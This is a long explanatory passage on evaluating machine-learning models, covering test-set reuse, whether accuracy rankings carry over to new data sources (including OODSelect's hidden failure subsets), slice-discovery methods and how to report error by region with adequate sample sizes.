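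### Reusing a test set, and the luck of one split

Picking the best of several models on one test set inflates the winner's score. Suppose ten models all have a true R-squared of 0.80, with normal errors that are independent between models. On a test set of 100 cases, chance alone makes each RMSE vary by about 7 per cent, and the best of the ten will have an R-squared of about 0.84 on average. With 10,000 test cases, it will be about 0.804. Real models tend to make similar errors on the same cases, which reduces this inflation.

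Roth measured two versions of this problem. In the first, the researcher trains one model with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices, and reports the best result. This raised the AUC by 0.137 in datasets of 50 cases but by only 0.005 in datasets of 10,000, as expected if the gain is pure luck. In the second, the researcher uses the test set to choose among different models and settings. This raised the AUC by 0.115 with 50 cases and still by 0.039 with 10,000. Roth attributes the gain that remains in large datasets to real differences between the models. The baseline was a model picked at random, so part of the gain is a real improvement and the distortion is smaller than these figures suggest.

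It is harder to tell how much reuse has distorted famous benchmarks. Roth cites a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, who built a new test set for the image benchmark ImageNet by following the original procedure. Every model's accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. Roth attributes the drop to years of reuse, but Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder to classify.

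A score from a single split also depends partly on luck, especially if the split holds out groups. *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026) predicts which of 2,039 molecules can enter the brain. Its best model had an average AUC of 0.972 with random splits and 0.959 over 200 scaffold splits. The 95 per cent interval was 0.011 wide for random splits but 0.0265 wide for scaffold splits, partly because the molecules belong to only 1,102 scaffold groups. The scaffold interval is about twice as wide as the drop in average AUC, so a researcher who tried only one scaffold split could easily have seen no drop.

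Cross-validation averages over several splits, but researchers tend to overstate how precise the average is. Roth set aside half of each dataset to get a good estimate of a model's true AUC, then ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half and calculated the usual 95 per cent interval. The interval contained the estimate from the first half only 55 per cent of the time. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the five scores by √5, as if the scores were independent, but any two of the five models share three quarters of their training data. Without that division, the interval contained the estimate about 87 per cent of the time.

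## Does a good score in one setting carry over to others?

Holding out whole sites or years still tests a model on data from the same dataset. People often use a model on data from another source, such as a different hospital's X-rays, and its accuracy usually drops. Someone who only has to choose between models could accept this drop, as long as the best model in the original setting is also the best in the new one.

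### Accuracy on the line

Early evidence was encouraging. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on test cases from the same source as its training data against its accuracy on cases from a different source, and the points often lay close to a straight line.

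One group of 1,060 models was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. When the new source was a second collection made in nearly the same way, the line had an R-squared of 0.997. For 162 models that classify satellite images, the R-squared was 0.984, even though the new images came from later years and the score was accuracy in the region of the world where the model did worst.

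The plots don't use plain percentages. Miller and colleagues convert each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. The trend is then:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + b

With a = 0.7 and b = 0, models with original accuracies of 90, 95 and 99 per cent would have new accuracies of about 82, 88 and 95 per cent. All three models do worse, but their ranking stays the same.

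If such a line holds, scores from the original setting are enough to rank the models in the new one, without labelling cases from there. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, call this useful for model selection. They add that it doesn't show how accurate a model will be in the new setting, because finding the line takes labelled cases from that setting. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a newer test of image classifiers, also finds that accuracy in the original and new settings is correlated. Larger models lost less accuracy in its tests, but their higher original accuracy explained the advantage.

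The R-squared of 0.997 is so high partly because the models range from very weak to very strong. By the conversion formula, the typical distance from the line is still about 5 per cent of the models' spread, so two models much closer together than that can easily swap ranks.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, models that detected tumours with 95 per cent accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent accuracy, the same as guessing, to 95 per cent at a new one.

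A mathematical model partly explains the line. In this model, the cases in each class form a round cloud in a space with many dimensions. The new setting brings the clouds closer together or spreads them out, which affects all classifiers in the same way. It also moves the clouds in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one any given classifier relies on, so the move has little effect. This reasoning fails if the change affects something the classifiers have learned to use.

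### How OODSelect looks for hidden failures

Suppose one hospital's X-rays of patients with a certain disease often carry an irrelevant marking. A model that relies on the marking will be more accurate at that hospital but less accurate at one that doesn't use it. The link between the marking and the disease is a spurious correlation. If such correlations mattered much, models with higher accuracy in the original setting would often do worse in the new one. Many researchers therefore took "accuracy on the line", the pattern in which models that do better in one setting also do better in another, as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare.

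*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), a paper led by Olawale Salaudeen, argues instead that the usual benchmarks leave out the changes that would do harm. A second paper, by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looks for harm that averaging over a benchmark's cases conceals. Its search method, OODSelect, works as follows:

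1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the original sources, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out cases from those sources.
2. Run every model on every case from the new source, and record whether each answer is right.
3. Choose a subset size, S, and give every new case a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights step by step to make this sum as small as possible: the correlation between the models' original accuracy and their accuracy on the weighted cases, plus λ × (S − the total weight)². The second term, whose strength is set by λ, keeps the total weight close to S.
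5. Take the selected cases and recalculate the correlation using models that played no part in the selection.

For the chest X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four public collections to tell whether an X-ray shows anything abnormal. They then tested the models on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a single institution. The correlation between accuracy on the original collections and accuracy on MIMIC-CXR was 0.86 over all 71,433 of the new X-rays, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77 per cent).

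They ran the search on seven new sources and looked for the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The table uses the figures from their appendix, which gives −0.46 instead of −0.60 for the 55,000 X-rays. The rank correlations, in brackets, depend only on the order of the models:

| New source | Correlation, all cases | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|
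| Chest X-rays, new institution | 0.85 (0.84) | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 (−0.32) |
| Toxic comments, new demographic groups | 0.98 (0.90) | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 (−0.73) |
| Tumours in tissue, hospital 5 | 0.80 (0.48) | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 (+0.28) |
| Everyday photos, new collection (VLCS) | 0.95 (0.61) | 800 (30%) | −0.33 (−0.43) |
| Tumours in tissue, hospital 4 | 0.99 (0.81) | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 (−0.28) |
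| Wildlife photos, new camera location | 0.89 (0.60) | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 (−0.54) |
| Sketches, after photos, paintings and cartoons (PACS) | 0.81 (0.67) | 250 (6%) | −0.30 (+0.35) |

Salaudeen and colleagues report that their conclusions hold under rank correlations. That is true for the X-rays, but in two rows the rank correlation on the subset is positive, so the more accurate models still tended to rank higher there. The rank correlations over all cases also weaken the original optimistic finding. For the VLCS photos, the correlation is 0.95 but the rank correlation is only 0.61, so the 0.95 is a less safe basis for choosing a model than it looks.

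### Who was in the X-ray subset?

The share of normal results was 39 per cent in the subset of 55,000 X-rays and 38 per cent in the full set. The prevalence of "Pleural Other", which covers some disorders of the lining around the lungs, was 68 per cent in the subset and 61 per cent overall. These percentages can't all be shares of the same X-rays, because a normal X-ray shows no such disorder, yet 39 and 68 add up to more than 100. The subset also differed significantly from the full set in its mix of sexes and races and in its share of patients with support devices.

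The differences are easier to see in the wildlife photos. The photos OODSelect selected include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those it left out include bobcats in daylight at the centre of the picture. Where the differences were less obvious, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what set the selected photos apart, but the descriptions were unreliable.

OODSelect picks cases by looking at which models got them right, so a hospital can't tell whether its next patient belongs to the subset.

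### Would a search always find a bad subset?

An obvious objection is that anyone who searches through enough subsets will find one that reverses the ranking. Suppose model A is right on 900 of 1,000 new cases and model B on 800:

| | Cases | In the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 750 | 750 |
| Only A right | 150 | 49 |
| Only B right | 50 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 899 |

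If we drop 101 of the cases that only A gets right, B wins by 800 to 799 on the remaining 90 per cent of the data, even though A is clearly the better model. A and B do equally well on most of the remaining cases, which make the subset larger without affecting which model wins. The weaker model will win on some subset whenever it gets at least one case right that the stronger one gets wrong, and this could happen by chance.

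Salaudeen and colleagues ran several controls. Two of them replace the selected X-rays with the same number of others:

| Number of X-rays | Selected by OODSelect | Random | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The random subsets show that a smaller sample doesn't by itself reverse the correlation. But they don't answer the objection, because they were drawn at random and not found by a search. The comparison with the most misclassified cases shows that OODSelect does more than collect the hardest X-rays.

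Testing on separate models gives a better answer. Salaudeen and colleagues searched with 60 per cent of the models, chose the best version of the search with another 20 per cent, and calculated the final correlations with the remaining 20 per cent. The ranking of those remaining models still reversed, which would not have happened if the search had only exploited chance differences, like those that could separate A from B. The X-ray result also held, though more weakly, when the two groups came from different families of neural network.

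These controls make it unlikely that the X-ray result is just an accident of the search. But the final models were tested on the same X-rays that OODSelect had searched, so the test used new models but no new patients. To test the result on new patients, researchers would need a rule that assigns them to the subset without using the models' predictions.

### Are spurious correlations the cause?

Wrong labels in the new data could also reverse the ranking. In a two-class task, a model that finds the true class 90 per cent of the time scores only 10 per cent on the mislabelled cases, while one that finds it 80 per cent of the time scores 20 per cent. The same reversal would happen with models that took no part in the search. The three largest subsets all come from two-class tasks.

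Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the most misclassified cases rule out wrong labels as the cause of the reversal, since the correlation on those cases is usually near zero. But those cases may include both mislabelled and difficult ones, so the control is not conclusive. General-purpose vision-language models, which they used without any training on the original sources, provide stronger evidence. Wrong labels should have lowered the scores of the better vision-language models too, but the correlation for these models was 0.94 on selected X-rays. This suggests that the reversal comes from what the other models learned in training, although the vision-language models may have seen some of these public datasets before.

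Errors in the training labels can also affect whether a good score carries over. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained over 400 models on satellite images after creating an artificial link between an image's region and its label. With correct labels, models that did better on the original data also did better on new data, despite the spurious link. When Sanyal and colleagues corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and the models memorised the training set perfectly, those with better scores on the original data tended to do worse on new data. Among models that did not fully memorise the training set, the correlation between the two scores was positive, though weaker than with correct labels. A spurious link may therefore do little harm to the ranking of models unless it combines with another problem, such as label errors.

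### Was the best model really the worst?

In the conference version of their abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the line "can be" an artifact of aggregation, while another version has "is often". Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the paper's authors, goes further in MIT's press article, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), warning that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data".

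The 6 and 75 per cent are the sizes of the smallest and largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. Such a correlation is much weaker than a complete reversal. If the accuracies follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the chance that two randomly chosen models keep their order is:

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

If the correlation between models' accuracy in the original setting and in the new one is 0.86, the model that was more accurate originally is still more accurate in 83 per cent of pairs. It does worse than the other model in 70 per cent of pairs if the correlation is −0.60, and in 60 per cent if it is −0.30.

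The press wording is more accurate for smaller subsets. On 40,000 of the X-rays, just over half, the correlation is −0.97, and about 92 per cent of pairs would change order. Even then, the correlation doesn't measure how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing the model with the best original score. The best and worst models on the subset could differ by 20 percentage points or by 0.2. As the example of A and B shows, a subset can also be large mainly because it includes many cases that all the models handle equally well.

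### Does success on one new test set predict success on another?

Testing models on one new source may not reveal much about the next. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, studied two families of older language models, OPT and OLMo2. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, so guessing gives 50 per cent. They trained each model on 128 examples from one dataset and tested it on that dataset and seven others. These are the accuracies of the largest models after training on a dataset called SNLI:

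| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same source) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT scores 16 points higher than OLMo2 on SciTail but 20 points lower on PAWS, so a researcher who used only one of these as the new test set would choose a different model depending on which one it was. Either gap would be hard to predict from the SNLI scores.

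Boglioni and colleagues tested whether a model that does well on one new test set tends to do well on others. Correlating the raw scores would be misleading, because better accuracy on the original task tends to raise all of them. Instead, they measured accuracy at several points during training and fitted a curve that predicts the score on each new test set from accuracy on the original task. For each pair of new test sets, they then correlated the residuals, meaning how far the model's scores were above or below the curve's predictions.

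No consistent pattern emerged. Scores on the same two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were no more consistent. Part of this may be noise, because OPT 30B was close to guessing on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, and small changes around 50 per cent are weak evidence of whether an ability carries over. The results also cover only one task. Still, they do not support the common practice of testing on a single new dataset and concluding that a model generalises.

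Some new test sets are also worse guides than the original one. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on a dataset called SQuAD to find the answer to a question in a passage of text. Earlier research had identified shortcuts these models use, such as picking an answer close to words from the question. For each of five shortcuts, Štefánik and colleagues split the SQuAD test cases into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't, and measured how much less accurate the models were on the second group.

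They then checked whether scores on other datasets ranked the models in the same order as their reliance on shortcuts. The rank correlation was 0.75 or higher for three of the datasets and 0.70 for the ordinary SQuAD test. For the other two, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, it was only 0.25 and 0.09. A user who chose the top model on NaturalQuestions or NewsQA could end up with one that relies on shortcuts 23 per cent more than the best available model.

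One reason may be that the datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on SearchQA lost about five times as much accuracy as SQuAD-trained models when the shortcuts stopped working. A model can therefore get a good score on data from another source by relying on the same shortcut that helped it on the original data.

### How many scenarios are enough?

If a model passes its test in every one of k scenarios drawn at random from all those in which people will use it, the share of scenarios where it would fail is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most:

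1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Scenarios tested, all passed | Largest plausible share of failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

A single success therefore rules out very little. Even these figures are optimistic for most published tests, because researchers usually use whatever datasets are available instead of drawing scenarios at random.

Few developers can test a model at 59 hospitals, but a hospital that wants to use one only needs to know how well the model works on the hospital's own patients. A model like those tested on Camelyon17 could be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent accurate in a new setting. Testing it on 50 labelled images, each from a different local patient, would give an estimate of its accuracy with a standard error of at most 7 points. Fifty images are enough to tell a nearly useless model from an excellent one, but far too few to find a subset of the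 hospital's cases where the model does badly.

A developer who sells to many hospitals needs to test a model in several scenarios, and how the scenarios differ matters more than how many there are. In the question-answering study, the best single new dataset tracked reliance on shortcuts slightly better than the average over all of them. Testing at ten hospitals that put the same marking on their X-rays would not reveal that a model depends on the marking, but testing at one hospital without it could.

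## How should accuracy be reported region by region?

A hospital that tests a model on 50 of its own patients gets one overall score. To find where the model is weak, it has to sort the test cases into regions and calculate the error in each. Staff must be able to recognize a region before they know the outcome, because that is when they decide whether to rely on a prediction. For example, they can tell beforehand that an X-ray came from a portable machine. Grouping cases by their outcome, such as all the hottest days, causes other problems.

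### Bins of one input

The simplest method is to sort the test cases by one input, split the list into bins of equal size and calculate the error in each bin. In *A differentiable machine learning small-angle X-ray scattering analysis framework for structure elucidation*, Bånkestad, Barman and colleagues (2026) did this for a surrogate that predicts how lipid nanoparticles, the fatty particles that carry the RNA in some vaccines, scatter X-rays. The surrogate takes nine inputs, such as the particle's radius and shell thickness, and predicts a scattering curve in about a millisecond, while the simulation takes 1.5 seconds.

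Bånkestad and colleagues' surrogate had a mean absolute error of 0.028 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 7 per cent of the intensity, across 1,024 test curves. They use it to search a wide range of structures for ones that match a measured curve. If the surrogate were inaccurate in one region, the search could return false matches there. They therefore also binned the test curves by each input in turn and plotted the median and interquartile range of the RMSE in each bin. For most inputs, the error was about the same in every bin.

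These plots are easy to read, and each bin has plenty of cases, about 102 curves if there are ten bins. But every bin averages over the other eight inputs, so the plots can miss a failure that depends on two inputs together. Suppose the RMSE is 3 when two inputs are both high or both low, and 1 when only one is high. If the four combinations are equally common, the RMSE is √((9 + 1)/2) = 2.2 in the high half and the low half of each input. Both plots would be flat, even though the error is three times as large for some combinations as for others.

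Plotting medians makes failures in small regions even harder to see. Suppose the errors are ten times as large where two unrelated inputs are both in their top tenth. That corner holds only 1 per cent of all curves, but 10 per cent of the curves in the top bin of either input. The RMSE in that bin would be 3.3 times as high as in the input's other bins, while the median would rise only to the 56th percentile of the errors outside the corner.

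Binning all the inputs at once would reveal such combinations, but the number of cells grows far too fast:

| Bins per input | Cells with nine inputs | Test curves per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 | 2 |
| 3 | 19,683 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1,953,125 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 1,000,000,000 | 0.000001 |

A compromise is to cross two inputs at a time. Nine inputs form 36 pairs, and with five bins per input, every pair has 25 cells of about 41 curves each. This would expose both failures above, but not a failure that depends on three inputs.

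Another option is to test the surrogate where people will use it. When Bånkestad and colleagues fitted a measured curve, the solutions fell into five clusters, each with its own combination of inputs. Their conclusions depend mostly on the surrogate's accuracy in those clusters. Simulating 200 new curves in each cluster would take about 25 minutes at 1.5 seconds per curve.

### Categories that users know

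The natural regions are often categories that people already use, such as hospitals, load levels or patient types, so readers can look up their own case. But somebody has to think of the right category and record it. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for comparing language models, notes that it is often hard to know in advance which groups matter, and that searching recorded categories fails if the relevant one is missing.

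Categories multiply in the same way as bins. Crossing gender with skin type was easy in *Gender Shades* because it made only four groups.

### Distance from the training data

Models tend to do worse on cases unlike those they trained on, so a modeller can also define regions by how well the training data cover them. Kane and colleagues did this for their laser-plasma surrogates by counting training runs in small cubes of input space. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, weigh up three ways to measure coverage:

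- **The convex hull** is the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the training cases. It can include large gaps. If the training cases lie on a circle, the hull includes the empty middle.
- **The distance to the nearest training cases** depends on the formula for distance and on how many neighbours count. With only one neighbour, a case beside a single stray training case looks as well covered as a case in a crowd.
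- **The density of training cases** allows for gaps, strays and separate clusters.

They chose density, and their method has four steps:

1. Rescale every input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Place a small bump over each training case and add the bumps together. The bumps they use fall to exactly zero beyond a fixed width.
3. For a new case, calculate d = 1 − (density at the new case)/(highest density at any training case). A d of 0 means the densest part of the training data, and a d of 1 means that no training case is within reach.
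4. Choose a cutoff. Cases with a lower d are in the model's domain, and the rest are outside it.

Setting the cutoff requires cases with known errors and a definition of a reliable prediction. Schultz and colleagues call a group of predictions reliable if its RMSE is below the standard deviation of the target, which is the same as an R-squared above 0. They call a single prediction reliable if its error is below the target's mean absolute deviation. Both standards are lenient because they only require the model to do better than predicting the mean. A user with a stricter tolerance would need a different cutoff.

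They then chose the cutoff with the best F1, the combination of precision and recall that also appears in the crystal benchmark. These are their results for single predictions by random forests:

| Dataset | Reliable predictions, all cases | Reliable predictions, cases inside the domain | Share of reliable predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 57% | 96% | 89% |
| Friedman (synthetic) | 73% | 93% | 86% |
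| Fluence | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| Steel strength | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Superconductors | 62% | 62% | 100% |

In the last three datasets, every case passes the cutoff, so the flag is useless. The density is still somewhat informative there, and a stricter cutoff would make the accepted predictions more reliable but would also reject some good ones.

The method worked much better for groups of cases with similar d than for single predictions, partly because a single error can be small by luck. For the random forests, it classified every group correctly on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, superconductors, every group it accepted was reliable, but it rejected 39 per cent of the reliable groups. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge a slight circularity, since they used d both to form the groups and to classify them. The results support reporting a model's RMSE in several bands of density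 more than they support trusting a flag on one prediction.

Some models already flag individual predictions. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) sets density cutoffs for models of 33 properties, and the online versions of these models label each new prediction as inside or outside the domain.

Density also gives every input the same weight, so a case that is unusual only in an irrelevant input looks far from the training data. Even where training data are dense, a model can fail if the target is noisy or changes abruptly.

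### Searching for weak groups automatically

If nobody knows which groups to check, a program can search for them. An early one, Slice Finder, comes from Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*. A "slice" is a group of cases that share certain input values. The main version of the search works like this:

1. Divide every numerical input into ranges, so that each input has a short list of possible values.
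2. Form all the groups with one condition, such as "education = doctorate", and compare the average loss in each group with the average for everyone else.
3. Report a group if the difference is large compared with the spread of the losses, and a significance test suggests that it is not due to chance.
4. Add a second condition to the groups that did not qualify, then a third, and stop after finding as many weak groups as the user requested.

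The search favours large groups with short descriptions because these are easier to understand and act on. Chung and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, is 0.35 over 30,000 people but 0.56 for the 400 people with doctorates.

Slice Finder can also train a decision tree to separate the model's mistakes from its correct predictions. The tree is often faster than the full search, but it divides the data into groups that don't overlap, so it can miss one of two overlapping weak groups. In a test on synthetic data with planted weaknesses, the full search was more accurate than the tree, and both did better than clustering similar cases.

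The number of groups in the full search grows as it does with crossed bins. Fifteen inputs with five values each give 75 groups with one condition, 2,625 with two and 56,875 with three. *AutoSlicer* (2022) keeps the search manageable by limiting how many inputs it combines and skipping groups below a minimum size. If the test set had only 20 cases at level D of the machine example, a minimum of 50 would exclude that level.

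These programs need inputs with meaningful names, which the pixels of an image don't have. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) handles images and similar data. It converts each image into a list of numbers, using a network trained on images with text so that similar content gets similar numbers. It then clusters images that are alike in content, true label and predicted label, and looks for the phrase that best matches each cluster.

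To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 cases with a known weak group. Some groups were rare in the training data, some broke a correlation that the model relied on, and some had many wrong labels. Domino learned its clusters on one set of data and was then used to find the weak group in another. It succeeded in 36 per cent of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Since it missed almost two thirds of the weak groups, a search that finds nothing is poor evidence that a model has none.

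Newer methods have improved on this in benchmark tests. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use a type of model that first predicts human-readable concepts, such as "blonde hair", and then predicts the class from those concepts. Their search takes the misclassified cases, identifies the concepts that most affect the predictions and clusters the cases by those concepts. The table shows what share of the ten most typical members of a discovered group belonged to the planted weak group:

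| Dataset | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (land birds or water birds) | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA (celebrity photos) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift (cats or dogs) | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum (adding two digits) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

The comparison favors CB-SLICE because its concept labels include the attributes that define the planted groups. In Waterbirds, for example, the weak groups are birds on the wrong background, and the background is one of the labelled concepts. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do worse when the list of concepts is incomplete.

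Some of the groups it found would not show up if the data were binned by one input at a time. Blonde hair and "no big nose" are both common in the celebrity photos, but while about 22 per cent of the women have both, only about 1.5 per cent of the men do. The model systematically misclassified a group of these men.

A cluster of errors can suggest where a model is weak, but it can't show how accurate the model is there, because it contains only cases the model got wrong. The modeller has to describe the cluster as a rule about inputs, then score every case that fits the rule, including those the model got right. In the Waterbirds dataset, many of the errors are pictures of land birds on water, but the model classifies about 80 per cent of such pictures correctly.

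Other recent work tries to make the groups more coherent or less dependent on arbitrary boundaries:

- *AIA²* (2026) clusters text by both its content and the model's behaviour. Clustering by content alone ignores how the model behaves, while clustering by predictions alone mixes unrelated texts.
- *CASPER* (2026) describes a relative of Domino called EDisa, which clusters cases partly by the distance between the prediction and the true value. That makes it a more natural choice for numerical errors.
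- *GH-ESD* (2025) objects that a fixed boundary makes the results sensitive to noise. It tests whether the error rises steadily as images fit a description more closely.
- *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) asks a person to confirm whether selected cases belong to a suspected weak group, and uses the answers to find the rest.

### What to report for each region

Suppose the engineers with the machine surrogate test it on 1,000 random cases and compare it with an older formula. If errors at each load level are normal and centred on zero, their report might look like this, in degrees Celsius:

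| Load level | Cases | RMSE (95% interval) | Mean residual | 95th percentile of absolute error | Older formula's RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 0.50 (0.48 to 0.53) | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 200 | 0.80 (0.73 to 0.89) | −0.04 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| C | 80 | 1.5 (1.3 to 1.8) | 0.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| D | 20 | 6.0 (4.6 to 8.7) | 0.9 | 11.8 | 4.0 |

A reader needs the number of cases to judge how reliable the other figures are. The mean residual shows whether the predictions are too high or too low on average, which RMSE can't show. At level D it is 0.9 °C, but its standard error is 6.0/√20 = 1.3 °C, so it could easily be due to chance. A mean residual of 5 °C with the same RMSE would probably not be due to chance. The remaining errors would have a standard deviation of √(36 − 25) = 3.3 °C, so adding 5 °C to every prediction would cut the RMSE from 6.0 to 3.3 °C.

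A high percentile is useful to someone who cares about rare large errors, but estimating it takes many cases. With 20 cases, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of the errors reaches the true 95th percentile. With 59 cases, that chance is below 5 per cent. The 11.8 °C figure was calculated by assuming that the errors are normally distributed.

The baseline is the older formula, which has an RMSE of 1.43 °C over all 1,000 cases, compared with 1.10 °C for the surrogate. The surrogate is therefore more accurate overall, but it is less accurate at level D. To check such a difference, the engineers should subtract one model's squared error from the other's for each case and calculate an interval for the average difference. Some cases are hard for both models, and subtracting removes much of that shared variation.

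*Reduced-Order Surrogates for Forced Flexible Mesh Coastal-Ocean Models* (Petersen, Mariegaard and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy by region more fully than most papers. Its surrogates imitate MIKE 21, a physics model of water levels and currents, in three seas. In the southern North Sea, R-squared for the water level is 0.993, but a map of RMSE shows errors of up to about 20 cm in the shallow Wadden Sea. The paper also reports high percentiles of the error, such as the 99th, which in the Adriatic is 2.7 per cent of the local range for the water level and 34 per cent for the eastward current.

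MIKE 21, the physics model that the surrogate imitates, serves as the baseline for comparing predictions with real measurements. The surrogate's largest RMSE was 17.5 cm, at the North Sea station J61, where MIKE 21's was 16.4 cm. Most of that error therefore came from the physics model or from conditions that neither model captures. At a platform near Venice, the surrogate that best imitated MIKE 21 had an RMSE of 6.4 cm, about 12 per cent higher than MIKE 21's. A second surrogate, slightly worse at imitating MIKE 21, was closer to the measurements, with an RMSE of 6.0 cm.

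### Why R-squared needs care in a narrow region

The load-level table omits R-squared because it depends on how wide the engineers make each region. Suppose temperatures at level A have a standard deviation of 5 °C. R-squared is then 1 − 0.25/25 = 0.99. If the engineers split level A into narrow bands, each with a standard deviation of only 0.5 °C, R-squared falls to 0 in every band, although the errors are the same.

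In a small region, the variance in the denominator is also uncertain. One unusual temperature among 20 could raise it considerably and make the model look better. Anyone who wants a score without units can divide each region's MSE by one fixed variance, as Klotz and colleagues propose, or by the baseline's MSE in the same region. Dividing by the baseline's MSE gives 36/16 = 2.25 for the surrogate at level D, so its mean squared error is more than twice the older formula's.

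### How many cases does a region need?

If errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the sum of n squared errors divided by σ² has a mean of n and a variance of 2n. The relative standard error of the MSE is therefore √(2n)/n = √(2/n). Taking the square root halves a small relative error, so:

Relative standard error of RMSE ≈ 1/√(2n)

A 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side. For an interval of plus or minus 10 per cent, 1.96/√(2n) must equal 0.10, which gives n = 192. Errors with heavier tails need more cases. In general, the relative standard error is about ½√((k − 1)/n), where k is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. It is 3 for normal errors and 6 for Laplace errors:

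| Width of 95% interval | Cases needed, normal errors | Cases needed, Laplace errors |
|---|---|---|
| ±20% | 48 | 120 |
| ±10% | 192 | 480 |
| ±5% | 768 | 1,921 |

With only 20 cases, the approximation gives a symmetric interval of plus or minus 31 per cent. The exact calculation for normal errors, which uses the chi-squared distribution, gives an asymmetric interval of 4.6 to 8.7 °C for level D. Even the lower end is three times the RMSE at level C, so 20 cases are enough to show that level D is worse, but not by how much.

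These formulas assume independent cases. A year of half-hourly predictions, like those of Petersen and colleagues, contains 17,520 cases for each place, but the water level at noon is much like the level at 12:30. Treating them as independent would make the interval far too narrow. One remedy is the block bootstrap, in which the modeller repeatedly draws whole weeks or storms at random, with replacement, and recalculates the RMSE each time. The spread of the results gives the interval. For medical data, the blocks would be patients.

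### Oversampling rare regions

Only 2 per cent of random cases are at level D, so the engineers would need about 9,600 random cases to get 192 there. They would need far fewer if they chose the cases by level. With 250 cases at each level, the interval for level D narrows to 5.5–6.6 °C, while the interval for level A widens slightly to 0.46–0.55 °C.

A plain average over this test set would give an RMSE of 3.1 °C, because a quarter of the cases are now at level D. To get the overall RMSE of 1.10 °C for normal use, the engineers weight each level's MSE by its true share of use. Each case at level A then counts 0.70/0.25 = 2.8 times, and each case at level D 0.02/0.25 = 0.08 times.

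In this example, oversampling also makes the overall score more precise. With 1,000 random cases, the standard error of the overall RMSE is about 0.13 °C, mostly because the few cases at level D contribute so much of the squared error. With 250 cases per level, it falls to about 0.03 °C. The engineers need to know each level's true share and must draw the cases at random within each level. If they tested only the mildest conditions at level D, no weighting could correct the result.

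### False alarms

The more regions a modeller tests, the more likely it is that a sound one will look weak by chance. Suppose a model is equally accurate in 20 regions, and a separate test in each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Chung and colleagues put the chance of at least one false alarm in eight tests at 34 per cent. Testing the 900 cells formed by crossing pairs of inputs in the X-ray example would produce 45 false alarms on average, though many of the tests would share cases and so not be independent.

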